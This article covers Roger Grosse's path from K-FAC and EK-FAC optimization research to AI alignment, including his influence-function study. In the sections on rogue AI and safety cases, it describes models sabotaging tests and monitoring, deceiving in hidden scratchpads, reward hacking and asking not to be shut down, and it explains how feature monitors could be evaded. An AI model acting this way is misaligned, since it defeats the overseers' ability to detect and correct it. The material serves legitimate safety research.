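# Roger Grosse's move from optimization research to AI alignment

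## Roger Grosse and the optimization research

Roger Grosse is a machine learning researcher at the University of Toronto. His early work was on how neural networks train, and he now works mainly on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue goals that match what people intend and value. He earned two degrees at Stanford and then a doctorate in computer science at MIT in 2014, under Bill Freeman and Josh Tenenbaum, according to the biography in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's notice for his talk *On the origin of rogue AI*. He was a postdoctoral researcher at Toronto with Ruslan Salakhutdinov from 2014 to 2016 and stayed on as a professor. He is a founding member of the Vector Institute, an AI research institute, and has held a Canada CIFAR AI Chair since 2017, according to CIFAR's *Roger Grosse*. In 2023 he joined Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, and kept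 his professorship. His University of Toronto page lists him as associate professor of computer science, Schwartz Reisman Chair in Technology and Society, and member of technical staff on Anthropic's Alignment Science team.

The main tool Grosse later used in alignment work came from research on the much narrower question of how to take better steps when training a neural network.

### Loss, gradient and curvature

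A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. For each training example a loss function gives a number for how far the network's prediction lies from the right answer. Training means changing the weights until the average loss over the examples is small. The gradient is the list of slopes of that average loss, one slope per weight, and gradient descent moves every weight a little way downhill:

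w ← w − α∇J(w)

Here J is the average loss, ∇J is its gradient, and α is the learning rate, which sets the step size. In practice, people estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, and this is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

The slope of the loss at the current weights is only reliable close to them. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it describes the curvature, or how the slopes change as the weights move. The loss rises steeply in some directions and is nearly flat in others.

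In *Taylor Approximations*, a chapter of notes for a 2021 course, Grosse works out how uneven curvature affects gradient descent. Close to a minimum, the loss looks like a bowl. Along an axis of the bowl with curvature h, each step with learning rate α multiplies the remaining distance to the bottom by 1 − αh. If a bowl has two axes, one with curvature 100 and one with curvature 1, the learning rate has to stay below 0.02, or the steep coordinate overshoots by more each time and diverges. At a rate of 0.01, the steep coordinate reaches the bottom in a single step, while the flat one keeps 99% of its error per step and needs about 230 steps to shrink it tenfold. The flat direction is slow only because the steep one forces a step size that is far too small for it.

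Second-order optimization deals with this by using the curvature as well as the slope. In its purest form, Newton's method, the update is

w ← w − H⁻¹∇J(w)

which amounts to dividing the slope along each axis by the curvature along that axis. On an exact bowl this reaches the bottom in one step, however lopsided the bowl.

The loss of a real network curves downwards in some directions, and there Newton's method may head for a saddle point instead of a minimum. Grosse (2022), in *Second-Order Optimization*, a lecture from the next year's course, gives the usual remedies, which are to replace H with a related matrix that never has negative curvature, and to add a small constant to the curvature in every direction ("damping") so that nearly flat directions do not produce enormous steps. The 2021 notes also warn that slow progress along flat directions is not always bad, because those directions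 may not matter, or may be the ones in which the network overfits.

The most important replacement for H here is the Fisher information matrix, F. Computing it starts with running the network on an input, drawing an answer at random from the network's predicted probabilities, and taking the gradient of the loss for that answer. Multiplying this gradient by its own transpose gives a square matrix, and F is the average of these matrices over many inputs and answers. For the common loss functions, F equals the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix, a standard approximation to the Hessian, so it can replace H.

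A second-order step has to invert F, which is difficult because F has a row and a column for every weight in the network.

### K-FAC

Researchers had tried several ways around this before 2015. The simplest was to keep only the diagonal of the matrix, which takes little computation but ignores every interaction between weights. Some methods also kept small blocks, one for each unit of the network. Hessian-free optimization, which James Martens introduced in 2010, instead solves for each step with an inner loop of up to hundreds of iterations. It needed only about a hundred updates where diagonal methods needed ten thousand or more, but each update took a great deal of computation. In *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (2015), Martens and Grosse presented K-FAC, which aimed for steps nearly as good as the Hessian-free ones with an amount of computation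 closer to that of SGD. Its central approximation was similar to one Tom Heskes had proposed in 2000. Martens and Grosse name his work as the closest to theirs, and say that their changes to it, including damping that adapts during training, were crucial to making the method work well in practice.

The derivation starts from a single layer. The layer receives a vector of inputs a and multiplies it by its weight matrix W to get s = Wa. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to s, which ordinary training computes anyway. The slope for the weight that connects input j to output i is then just gᵢaⱼ. Stack all these slopes into one long column and the result is a ⊗ g, where ⊗ is the Kronecker product: replace each entry of the left-hand factor by that entry times the whole of the right-hand factor. The layer's block of the Fisher matrix is the average of this column times its own transpose:

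E[(a ⊗ g)(a ⊗ g)ᵀ] = E[aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ]

So far everything is exact. The approximation comes when Martens and Grosse move the average inside the product:

E[aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ] ≈ E[aaᵀ] ⊗ E[ggᵀ] = A ⊗ G

A is a matrix of statistics about the layer's inputs, and G is a matrix of statistics about the gradients at its outputs. For any two weights with inputs a₁ and a₂ and output gradients g₁ and g₂, the true entry in the block is the average of a₁a₂g₁g₂. K-FAC replaces this with the average of a₁a₂ times the average of g₁g₂. The two are equal if a₁a₂ is statistically independent of g₁g₂.

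In general they are not independent. Martens and Grosse call this "a major approximation" and do not expect it to become exact under any realistic assumptions. They show that the error would vanish if the four quantities followed a joint Gaussian distribution, but say they know of no argument for why the quantities should. They justify the step empirically. In a small network that classified handwritten digits, they compared the exact matrix with the approximate one and found that the approximation preserved the coarse structure.

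What the step buys is an identity from linear algebra:

(A ⊗ G)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ ⊗ G⁻¹

K-FAC can now invert the huge block by inverting only two small matrices, without writing out the large inverse. If V is the layer's gradient, arranged in the same shape as its weights, the K-FAC direction is G⁻¹VA⁻¹.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, leaving out biases. Its full curvature block is a million by a million, and its 10¹² entries would fill about four terabytes at four bytes each. A and G are both 1,000 by 1,000, so K-FAC stores only 2 million entries, or eight megabytes. The number of operations needed to invert a matrix grows roughly with the cube of its side, so it falls from on the order of 10¹⁸ to a few billion. In the 2022 lecture, Grosse counts the entries for three such layers: 9 trillion for the full matrix, 3 trillion if one treats the layers separately,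 and 6 million with K-FAC. Ignoring the links between layers cuts the total only by a factor of three, so nearly all of the saving comes from the factorization.

To test K-FAC, Martens and Grosse trained three deep autoencoders (networks that compress an image through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it), which were a standard hard benchmark for optimizers at the time. They compared K-FAC with a version of SGD with momentum, in which each step carries over part of the previous ones. Martens, Ilya Sutskever and two colleagues had described this version in 2013, and it was tuned for these problems. Martens and Grosse ran everything on one desktop machine with a 3-gigabyte graphics card. K-FAC's batches grew from 1,000 examples to the entire training set by the 500th update, while the baseline used fixed batches of 250 or 500.

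K-FAC made progress orders of magnitude faster per update than the baseline on all three problems. Each update took much more computation, but K-FAC was still clearly faster in wall-clock time. Without momentum, however, it was not significantly faster than the baseline. A more elaborate version that also modelled the links between neighbouring layers made 25% to 40% more progress per update, but its updates took more computation too, and Martens and Grosse thought the simple version was probably the better choice. All of these figures are for error on the training set, because they wanted to measure speed.

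These were small networks on a benchmark that suits second-order methods. In 2016, Grosse and Martens's follow-up paper, *A Kronecker-Factored Approximate Fisher Matrix for Convolution Layers*, extended K-FAC to the networks then standard in image recognition. The extended method trained them in 10 to 20 times fewer iterations than SGD, but was only "several times faster" in actual time. By 2022, Grosse was telling students that K-FAC's results were "sometimes amazing, sometimes meh."

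Batch size seems to be the explanation. According to the syllabus for the University of Toronto's *Neural Net Training Dynamics* (2022), noise in the gradient estimate limits progress when batches are small, and curvature limits it when they are large. A better curvature matrix can do little about noise. The 2015 experiments are consistent with this, since larger batches raised K-FAC's progress per update more than proportionally but helped SGD much less.

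K-FAC spread to uses beyond optimization, though it did not become the universal replacement for SGD that the first results might have suggested. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, call it "arguably one of the most prominent curvature approximations in deep learning". Besides optimization, they list uses in Bayesian deep learning, model compression and merging, and training data attribution, which estimates which training examples contributed to a given output. They also find it tedious to implement and hard to test.

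### What EK-FAC corrects

A rough curvature matrix does limited harm during training, because the next step can make up for a poor one. Accuracy matters more when an estimate rests on a single calculation with the matrix, because no later step can correct the error.

One weakness of K-FAC is that it forces the curvatures into a pattern that the true ones may not follow. Any curvature matrix of this kind can be described by a set of perpendicular directions (its eigenvectors) and the amount of curvature along each (its eigenvalues). In A ⊗ G, each direction combines an eigenvector of A with an eigenvector of G, and its curvature must be the product of the two matching eigenvalues. In the example layer, 2,000 numbers therefore determine a million curvatures, just as the row and column headings of a multiplication table determine every cell.

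George, Laurent and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*, keep K-FAC's directions but measure the curvatures directly. They rotate the gradients into those directions, square each coordinate and average the squares. Their method, eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC), adds a million numbers for the example layer, for a total of 3 million, which is still far fewer than 10¹².

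George and colleagues also prove that the correction never makes the approximation to the matrix worse. In coordinates aligned with K-FAC's directions, the choice of curvatures affects only the approximation's diagonal entries, and the measured values match the true matrix's diagonal exactly. The remaining error is off the diagonal, and K-FAC has the same error there because it uses the same directions. The total squared error over all entries is therefore at most K-FAC's. But an optimizer uses the matrix's inverse, and they say in a footnote that a closer matrix does not guarantee a closer update.

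As an optimizer, EK-FAC brought a modest gain. On an autoencoder for handwritten digits, it lowered the training loss faster per pass through the data than K-FAC did, and a variant that kept a running average of the curvatures was also faster in clock time. K-FAC with smaller batches caught up in clock time on a small image-recognition network, but EK-FAC stayed ahead on a deeper one. A result more relevant to later uses came from computing the directions only once, at the start of training. K-FAC's eigenvalues then quickly drifted away from the true ones, while EK-FAC's stayed much closer. EK-FAC was the version that Grosse and colleagues applied to large language models in 2023.

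### Training dynamics

Grosse's Toronto page lists three research aims besides faster training: generalization (how well a network does on examples outside its training set), uncertainty estimation (putting reliable error bars on predictions), and automatic tuning of hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that people otherwise pick by hand). All of these aims relate to the path the weights take during training.

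That path was the subject of a graduate course he taught in the winters of 2021 and 2022. The opening lecture, *A Toy Model* (Grosse, 2021), lists things that most researchers had believed ten years earlier, such as that networks of more than two layers are hard to train and that a model with far more parameters than data points will overfit. Experience had overturned all of these beliefs. The syllabus describes the course as "not an optimization class". Optimization researchers usually set a goal and look for a procedure certain to reach it, whereas Grosse wanted to explain why the procedures practitioners already used succeed. One week covered how the noise in SGD, which slows optimization, may help a network generalize. The last two weeks covered nested optimization problems. The standard example is hyperparameter tuning, where the inner problem is to fit the weights and the outer one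 is to pick the settings.

Some of this material seems relevant to Grosse's later work on AI alignment. The 2021 notes introduce the Gauss-Newton matrix through influence functions, which estimate how a model's outputs would change if the training data changed slightly, and cover its better-known use in optimization later. In the 2022 syllabus, Grosse gives a reason for studying training that has little to do with speed, which is that a large enough network may end up carrying out optimization of its own, whether or not anyone designed it to. He cites the unexpected reasoning abilities of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

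Alignment research deals with problems that a better optimizer does not fix. Training reduces a loss on a particular set of examples, and that loss may be a poor measure of what people want. Even if it is a good measure, a system can do well on the training examples and still pursue something else in situations they did not cover. The University of Toronto's *Past Courses* shows that Grosse was teaching a course on AI alignment by the winter of 2024.

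## Grosse's public reasons and arguments

Grosse had been writing and speaking publicly about the risks of advanced AI for more than two years before that course began. His earliest statement may be a profile on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology. The profile is undated but probably comes from around September 2021, since it gives his title as assistant professor, as does the notice for a talk he gave that month. In the profile, Grosse wrote that people seemed likely to build machines smarter than themselves "in the next few decades", and that the only hope for a good outcome was to prepare well in advance. He planned to do as much safety work as he could without lowering the standard of his research.

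The profile lists some of his group's current and planned projects. One was to train networks to give answers that are easy to check, using prover-verifier games, in which one network, the prover, argues for an answer and another, the verifier, learns when to accept it. The designers choose the rewards so that the players settle only on a proof system, a format in which the prover can back up true claims but not false ones. Another was on scaling laws, which describe how performance improves with more data and computing power and matter for forecasting AI progress. The group also wanted to know when mesa-optimizers are likely to arise. A mesa-optimizer is an algorithm inside a trained system that optimizes for its own objective, which may differ from the one the system was trained on.

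Half of Grosse's September 2021 talk, *How can deep learning research inform long-term AI safety?*, was about mesa-optimizers, and the other half was about forecasting when AI might reach human level. In the abstract, on the University of Toronto's *SRI Seminar Series* page, he compared mesa-optimizers to humans, whom evolution selected for passing on their genes but who now want many other things. He called the mesa-optimizer problem "still hypothetical". He granted that it may look impossible to prepare for something "probably decades or more into the future", but argued that people could lose control of systems far more capable than themselves, so they could not wait until the problem arose to deal with it. Most of the talk was to be about other people's work, with "a few tidbits" from his own.

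He joined Anthropic's alignment team in 2023, during a sabbatical, according to *What Now?* (2024), a University of Toronto page about a podcast episode featuring him. When he taught the alignment course in the winter of 2024, he was working with a much shorter timescale. He asked students "what if we succeed?" and told them that systems developed in the next few years could plausibly pursue goals without human oversight. He said that most present harms from AI come from the things people designed it to do, whereas a general system also brings risks in areas nobody thought to check. The first half of the course used idealized models of powerful agents, and the second covered practical methods for language models. As far as he knew, it was the fifth time a major university had taught the subject as a regular course.

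Grosse gave his fullest account of the change in a 2024 interview with University of Toronto Magazine. He had long followed the discussion of AI risk and had "sort of bought into the arguments" that very powerful systems would probably end badly for people. "But I thought that was far away," he said. He said progress had been much faster in the last few years. He recalled that in 2019 he would have said deep learning could do many amazing things but "it can't reason."

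Grosse's 2024 recollection is consistent with what he wrote in 2021, when he accepted the risk but thought it was decades away. His remark about 2019 is only a memory, but his 2022 syllabus, which mentions GPT-3's unexpected reasoning abilities, suggests that he had changed his mind by then. In 2021 he argued that the problem deserved work even if it was distant, while in 2024 he said he had refocused his research because it was near. His turn to safety clearly began about two years before he joined Anthropic, and it seems to have become more urgent as language models improved. None of these statements explains why he chose Anthropic in particular.

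Grosse writes on his current University of Toronto page that alignment "seems like the most important thing we can be working on now." He asks how to find the training examples behind a surprising behaviour, how to get reliable information from models that people don't fully trust, and how to remove dangerous information from a trained model. He also asks how anyone could assure the safety of a system capable of strategic deception, a question he addressed at length in late 2024.

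### How a language model could go rogue

Grosse told a Toronto panel that the early arguments about AI risk came more from philosophy than from science fiction, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI experts tackle questions about AI safety, ethics during panel discussion*. (An attendee's account, *Techophilosophy* (2024), dates the event to 10 September 2024.) The systems did not exist yet, so people used thought experiments, such as an AI whose every action serves one assigned role. The agents in these arguments plan far ahead, and today's language models do not look much like them.

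In *On the origin of rogue AI*, a talk on 16 October 2024, Grosse proposed a mechanism that would apply to language models. The organizers planned to post a recording, but only the abstract seems to be available, on the University of Toronto's *SRI Seminar Series* (2024) page. The abstract omits steps between its claims.

The argument starts with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Grosse claims that pre-training makes complex behaviours more compressible, meaning a shorter description can specify them. Making an untrained network cover up a mistake would require setting a vast number of weights correctly. A pre-trained model has already processed many stories of people covering up mistakes, so a short instruction or a small change to its weights may be enough.

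He then claims that an evolutionary search finds compressible behaviours more easily. Biologists picture a fitness landscape, in which each point is a possible organism and the height is its success at reproducing. Evolution tries small changes and keeps the ones that help. This works well on smooth slopes but badly where a useful trait needs many changes at once. A made-up example shows how much the length of the description could matter. If a behaviour takes 40 yes-or-no choices to specify, and only the complete set earns any reward, a blind search needs about a trillion tries. With 10 choices, it needs about a thousand.

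Grosse does not say in the abstract which searches he means, but the obvious candidate is reinforcement learning, which tries out behaviours and strengthens the ones that score well. Developers who keep whichever agents perform best would also be running such a search. The tendencies it might find include reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task), consequentialism (choosing actions for their results) and punishment. These can arise without anyone intending them, because a search keeps whatever scores well. Grosse concludes that if the hypothesis is right, continued scaling will make possible various catastrophes that had so far existed only in thought experiments.

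Researchers could test this by giving models that differ only in their amount of pre-training the same reinforcement learning, on tasks with a known loophole. Models with more pre-training should start exploiting the loophole sooner. That result alone would be ambiguous, since better models learn most things faster. A more direct test would measure the smallest change to the weights that produces each behaviour, because that is closer to what compressibility means.

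Other Anthropic research bears on the question indirectly. *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a January 2025 study listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, used documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. The result fits the idea that text about a behaviour can make the behaviour easier to reach, though it doesn't show that the whole landscape becomes smoother. *The Hot Mess of AI* (February 2026) examines whether models fail by systematically pursuing unintended goals or by taking nonsensical actions. If the failures of stronger models turned out to be mostly nonsensical, that would count against the prediction that scaling leads to consequentialism.

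### The safety case sketches

At the September panel, Grosse also discussed how developers could show that models with potentially catastrophic capabilities were under adequate safeguards. He thought this would take new research ideas. He said a developer's "Trust us" was "not a good foundation for policy."

Two months later Anthropic published his *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to deploy in a given setting. The idea comes from older branches of engineering. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, takes its definition of the term from a Ministry of Defence standard. ASL-4 is one of the AI Safety Levels in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stricter safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. ASL-4 covers models that could, for example, help cause a catastrophe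 with biological weapons or carry out AI research on their own.

In 2024 the simplest argument that a model was safe was that it couldn't cause a catastrophe. Grosse wanted to know what developers could argue once they could no longer rule out that capability. Test results would then be harder to trust, because a capable model might deliberately undermine the tests or the monitoring, which the post calls sabotage risk.

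The first sketch relies on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network is computing internally. A sparse autoencoder breaks the network's activity down into "features", patterns that tend to correspond to recognizable concepts. Developers would look for features of high concern, such as the intent to carry out a harmful plan, and monitor them during deployment. If these features activated more than a handful of times, the developers would go back to a weaker model.

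The developer would then need evidence that sabotage could not happen without setting off the monitor. In the sketch, this evidence comes from model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave. Researchers switch off the suspicious features and check that the misbehaviour stops. They adjust other features to raise a model's confidence that it is in a test, or that nobody is monitoring it, and see whether it acts differently. Finally, a red team tries to build a misaligned model that gets past all the checks. Developers must never use the suspicious features in training, because that could make them unreliable as a warning.

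The incentives sketch is about whether training encourages deception in the first place. Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model, trained on people's preferences, scores the answers. In the sketch, the language model reasons in a scratchpad that the reward model never sees. Researchers separate the samples with deceptive reasoning from the rest and compare their average rewards. A standard formula from evolutionary theory gives a rough idea of why this is informative. Let p be the share of deceptive samples, and let r_D and r_N be the average rewards of deceptive and non-deceptive ones. Under simple selection, p changes at a rate proportional to

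p(1 − p)(r_D − r_N)

Deception therefore spreads if it earns more reward than honesty, dies out if it earns less, and stays equally common if the rewards are equal. An average could hide a small group of highly rewarded deceptive samples, so researchers would also compare clusters of similar reasoning and track how the share of deception changes over training.

The remaining sketch, on AI control, assumes that the model may be malign and argues that restrictions and monitoring would still prevent a catastrophe.

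Grosse wrote in his post that "none of the sketches presented here fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk," and he described several gaps. A feature may not separate harmful thoughts from harmless ones, and the model organisms may not resemble a model that became misaligned by accident. A scratchpad may leave out some of the model's reasoning, and a model may behave differently in deployment than in training. The incentives argument also depends on assumptions about the pre-trained model that developers would have to justify separately. He offered the sketches as hypothetical examples, not official policy.

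### Objections to the sketches, and a real attempt

The interpretability sketch drew the most basic objections. In *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*, Goldowsky-Dill asked how anyone would find a feature of high concern. Sparse autoencoders generally learn only features that occur in the data, and these features should almost never occur in normal use. Researchers could look for them in an earlier version of the model, in transcripts of harmful behaviour, or in a model they had prompted or altered to behave badly, but they would then have to hope that the features work the same way in the deployed model. Goldowsky-Dill thought they might find enough evidence to call this likely, but would struggle to be highly confident. Someone who had apparently worked on the sketches agreed in a reply that this was an open problem, and suggested that combinations of features might work better than single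 ones. For example, the monitor could raise an alarm when the model represents a harmful plan but does not attribute it to a fictional character.

Another reader objected to the inference from the experiments. If switching off a feature stops the sabotage in every model organism, the feature was necessary in those models, but a different model could still use another combination of features. More intelligent models would presumably have more ways to do this. The objection seems right, and it means that the evidence gets weaker as models become more intelligent, which is when it matters most. A third reader was more hopeful and would have been over 80% confident of catching a given attempt at sabotage if the feature was necessary across a diverse and realistic set of model organisms and researchers had found it without much tuning. But this reader thought researchers were unlikely to find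 such a feature.

Readers still welcomed the post when it was shared on the forum LessWrong as *Anthropic: Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*. One commenter wrote that their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe would halve if companies routinely published and updated real safety cases in this much detail. After another commenter challenged this, the first commenter lowered the reduction to perhaps a quarter.

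A year later, Anthropic tried something close to a real safety case. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) assessed Claude Opus 4, which was already deployed. They concluded that the risk of the model contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not completely negligible. The report was a practice exercise because the model had not crossed Anthropic's ASL-4 threshold for AI research. It was reviewed by an internal team and by METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and had access to the unredacted text. Both accepted the conclusion but had doubts about some of the argument and evidence.

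The team had expected to make three independent arguments, that the model could not commit catastrophic sabotage, that it was not inclined to, and that the company would stop it if it tried. Bowman (2025) explained in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* why this did not work. Without monitoring, current models were already capable of "quite scary things". Bowman was fairly convinced that they had no hidden malign intentions, but could not rule out that something unusual would occasionally make a model act out of character. No leading developer had all the infrastructure needed to argue compellingly that it would stop a sabotage attempt. The team instead described nine representative pathways to catastrophe and used a few dozen smaller claims to argue that each was unlikely.

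*Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report* points out that the team used no methods that look inside the model, although interpretability was the basis of Grosse's first sketch. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has acknowledged more generally that AI as a whole is further ahead than efforts at interpretability. Bowman found that working with a real deployment was more useful than the detailed cases the company had earlier prepared for hypothetical models. The first full attempt looked quite different from any of the sketches, but they weren't a waste of time, since their purpose was to find out which research was missing.

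The team avoided the term "safety case" for its own report because, Bowman explained, in other fields the term implies rigorous methods and decades of statistics on failure rates, and AI safety has neither. Safety assurance specialists have also been critical. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds "significant limitations" in how alignment researchers have borrowed from their field, and reworks existing sketches into a case study on deceptive models and weapons capabilities. Time may also be short, and *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* argues that it is much easier to produce enough evidence to persuade an expert who studies all of it than to produce a case that outsiders can audit. Grosse's remark about trust seems to call for the auditable case.

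### Working inside an AI company

Grosse works for both a university and a company, and sees different roles for them. When Toronto appointed him to his Schwartz Reisman chair in 2024, he said academia was good for "more fundamental questions" and for research that might not be on "a company's critical path" but would help safety efforts at many organizations, according to the University of Toronto's *AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles at Schwartz Reisman Institute*. On the University of Toronto podcast, he called building AI systems while investigating their safety a "difficult needle to thread". As models become more capable, developers have to secure them against bad actors and make sure the models will not carry out harmful plans themselves.

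He made these remarks before the main disputes about Anthropic's conduct. When the company released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* argued that it might have abandoned an early promise about ASL-4. According to a later correction, Anthropic had discussed the change in a document linked from its website. In February 2026 the company decided to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

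If the critics are right about Anthropic, joining it is a problem even for a researcher whose own work is good, because talented staff help a developer compete and safety researchers also give it a reputation for responsibility. Some critics complain that people worried about AI risk kept recommending jobs at the company while it moved from cautious research towards commercial and military customers.

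The main argument for joining an AI company is access to evidence that outsiders can't see. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who held a Schwartz Reisman chair before Grosse, said on the same podcast that private companies were developing the technology almost exclusively, so the public and academics could not fully see how it worked. She proposed a national registry, with companies disclosing information to governments. Without something like that, much of the evidence stays inside the companies. Grosse's work on tracing outputs to training data requires that data, which developers seldom publish. The sabotage report took six months and conversations with hundreds of people. An outsider would have had little chance of finding one problem Bowman described, involving file permissions, which nobody had been tracking and which turned out to matter for two or three of the nine pathways.

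Staff can also change what a company does. According to Bowman and colleagues, work on the report led Anthropic to adjust its training so that models' reasoning would be easier to monitor. Some employees say publicly that much remains to be done. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for Anthropic's staff, describes most current models as "pretty well aligned" but argues that the hard part lies ahead. Grosse is among the colleagues thanked for comments, though he may not agree with all of it.

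Whether this outweighs the critics' objection depends on what Anthropic would do without such people. If it would build much the same systems anyway, their presence probably makes those systems safer. If they are part of the reason it can compete at all, the benefit is much less clear. The changes to training show that staff can improve the company's practices, but not that they can get it to slow down when doing so would hurt its business. The February 2026 decision is a reason to doubt that they can.

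## The 2023 study of influence functions in large language models

In August 2023 Grosse and a group at Anthropic published *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023), which applied EK-FAC to alignment. They took a response that a language model had given and looked for the training examples that had contributed most to making it likely.

A response on its own is weak evidence about the process behind it. If a model asks not to be shut down, it may be repeating a passage it was trained on, combining ideas from many texts, or following a plan, which in the extreme case could be to give whatever answers make it look harmless. In a talk that December, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse (2023) said that tests of inputs and outputs can't distinguish these explanations. Mechanistic interpretability might, but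 he called it "a very, very ambitious goal". Tracing a response to its training examples falls between these two approaches. Researchers can start from the behaviour they care about, in a large model, and still learn something about where it came from. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* explains that if the model were splicing passages together, the influential examples should contain nearly identical thoughts. If it had learned more general concepts, they should share a theme but not the wording.

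### Deriving the influence function

The direct way to measure a training example's effect is to add a copy of it, retrain the model and compare the results, but doing that for millions of examples would take too much computation. Influence functions estimate the effect from the finished model, without retraining it. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s to find data points with an outsized effect on an analysis, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them into deep learning.

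As before, J(w) is the average loss over N training examples. Let ℓ(w) be the loss on one further example, and let ε be how heavily that example counts. At ε = 0 it is absent, at ε = 1/N it counts as much as any other example, and a negative ε removes an example already in the data. The best weights now depend on ε:

w*(ε) = the w that minimizes J(w) + εℓ(w)

The slope at a minimum is zero, so for every ε

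∇J(w*(ε)) + ε∇ℓ(w*(ε)) = 0

Differentiating both sides with respect to ε gives

(H + ε∇²ℓ) dw*/dε + ∇ℓ = 0

where H is the Hessian of J. Setting ε to zero removes the second term in the bracket, and rearranging gives the influence function:

dw*/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓ

This expression has the same form as a Newton step, with the gradient of a single example in place of the average gradient. The step moves the weights towards a lower loss on that example, and H⁻¹ makes the step larger in directions where the loss on the other examples rises slowly. Multiplying by ε gives the estimated change in the weights.

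A simple example is a model with one weight, w, that estimates the mean of 1, 2 and 3. With a loss of ½(w − x)² for each point x, the best w is 2 and H is 1. If the point 8 is added, its gradient at w = 2 is 2 − 8 = −6, so its influence is 6. With three original points, ε is 1/3, so the predicted change is 6 × 1/3 = 2. The formula therefore predicts a new mean of 4, but the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 8 is 3.5.

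The prediction is too large because the new point also adds curvature, which a first-order estimate leaves out. The predicted change is 6ε, while the exact change is 6ε/(1 + ε). With three points the prediction is a third too large, but with a million it would be off by only one part in a million.

For a language model, the change in billions of weights is hard to interpret, so researchers pick a quantity f that they care about. Grosse and colleagues used the log-probability of a response given its prompt, and called the prompt and response together a query. By the chain rule, the influence of a training example on f is

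−∇fᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ

H⁻¹∇f depends only on the query, so a program can compute it once and then multiply it by the gradient of each training example.

### What the formula estimates in a neural network

The derivation works only if there is a single best set of weights and training has reached it. Neither condition holds for a large network. Many different settings of the weights can fit the data equally well, in which case the loss is flat in some directions and H has no inverse. People also stop training early, to save money or avoid overfitting, so the slope of the loss is not zero and some curvatures may be negative. Koh and Liang had found that influence estimates closely matched actual retraining for a simple linear classifier, but later researchers found poor matches for neural networks and concluded that the method was fragile.

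Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, a paper Grosse co-wrote, split the mismatch into five parts. Three of them come from a difference in the question:

- Retraining starts from scratch, whereas the formula starts from the finished weights.
- The damping needed to invert the matrix also keeps the weights close to where they were.
- Retraining a network that had not converged mixes the effect of the missing example with the effect of further training.

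The other two parts are real errors, one from the first-order approximation and one from solving for the inverse only roughly. In experiments ranging from linear classifiers to small language models, the first three parts accounted for most of the mismatch in neural networks.

They then defined the quantity that the formula does approximate, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). If wˢ stands for the final weights, whether or not training had converged, the PBRF is the w that minimizes

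D(w, wˢ) + εℓ(w) + (λ/2)‖w − wˢ‖²

D is a Bregman divergence, which here measures how far the network's predictions on the training data have moved from the ones it made at wˢ. The last term, with damping constant λ, penalizes movement of the weights themselves. At ε = 0 the minimum is exactly wˢ, so the problem of the missing optimum disappears. In words, the PBRF is how the finished network would change if it had to fit one example slightly better while disturbing its other predictions and its weights as little as possible. Its first-order approximation is

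−(G + λI)⁻¹∇ℓ

where G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, the same one that K-FAC approximates.

To test this, Bae and colleagues removed 20 examples, one at a time, from the training data of small image classifiers. For a plain two-hidden-layer network, the influence estimates failed to predict the results of retraining from scratch: the correlation was −0.55, and the rank correlation was 0.01. Their correlation with the PBRF was 0.98. For a deeper network, ResNet-20, the correlation was 0.09 with retraining and 0.81 with the PBRF.

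This justifies the method only for people who want to know the PBRF. A reader of *influence functions why what and how*, a post that explains the 2023 study, asked why anyone would want to know it, since the natural question about an example is what would have happened without it. Someone replied that retraining from a point near the final model is still informative, but misses data that set off an abrupt change earlier in training. Bae and colleagues argue that common uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, don't need exact retraining. That is convincing for mislabelled images, but less so for claims about how a language model acquired a tendency. Grosse and colleagues say they tested how well their estimates match the PBRF, not how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena they wanted to understand. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, still presents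 the PBRF as a remedy for the original formula's poor performance.

### Making the search affordable

Before 2023, the largest models to which anyone had applied influence functions had about 300 million parameters. One obstacle was inverting the curvature matrix. The standard method, an iterative solver named LiSSA, often needs thousands of steps for each query, and each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient. Grosse and colleagues replaced it with EK-FAC, an approximation they fitted once per model. Each query then needed only some matrix multiplications. EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction was useful because a language model's gradient is a sum over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a passage, and these are not independent. The correction measures the curvatures directly from the full sums, which captures part of that dependence.

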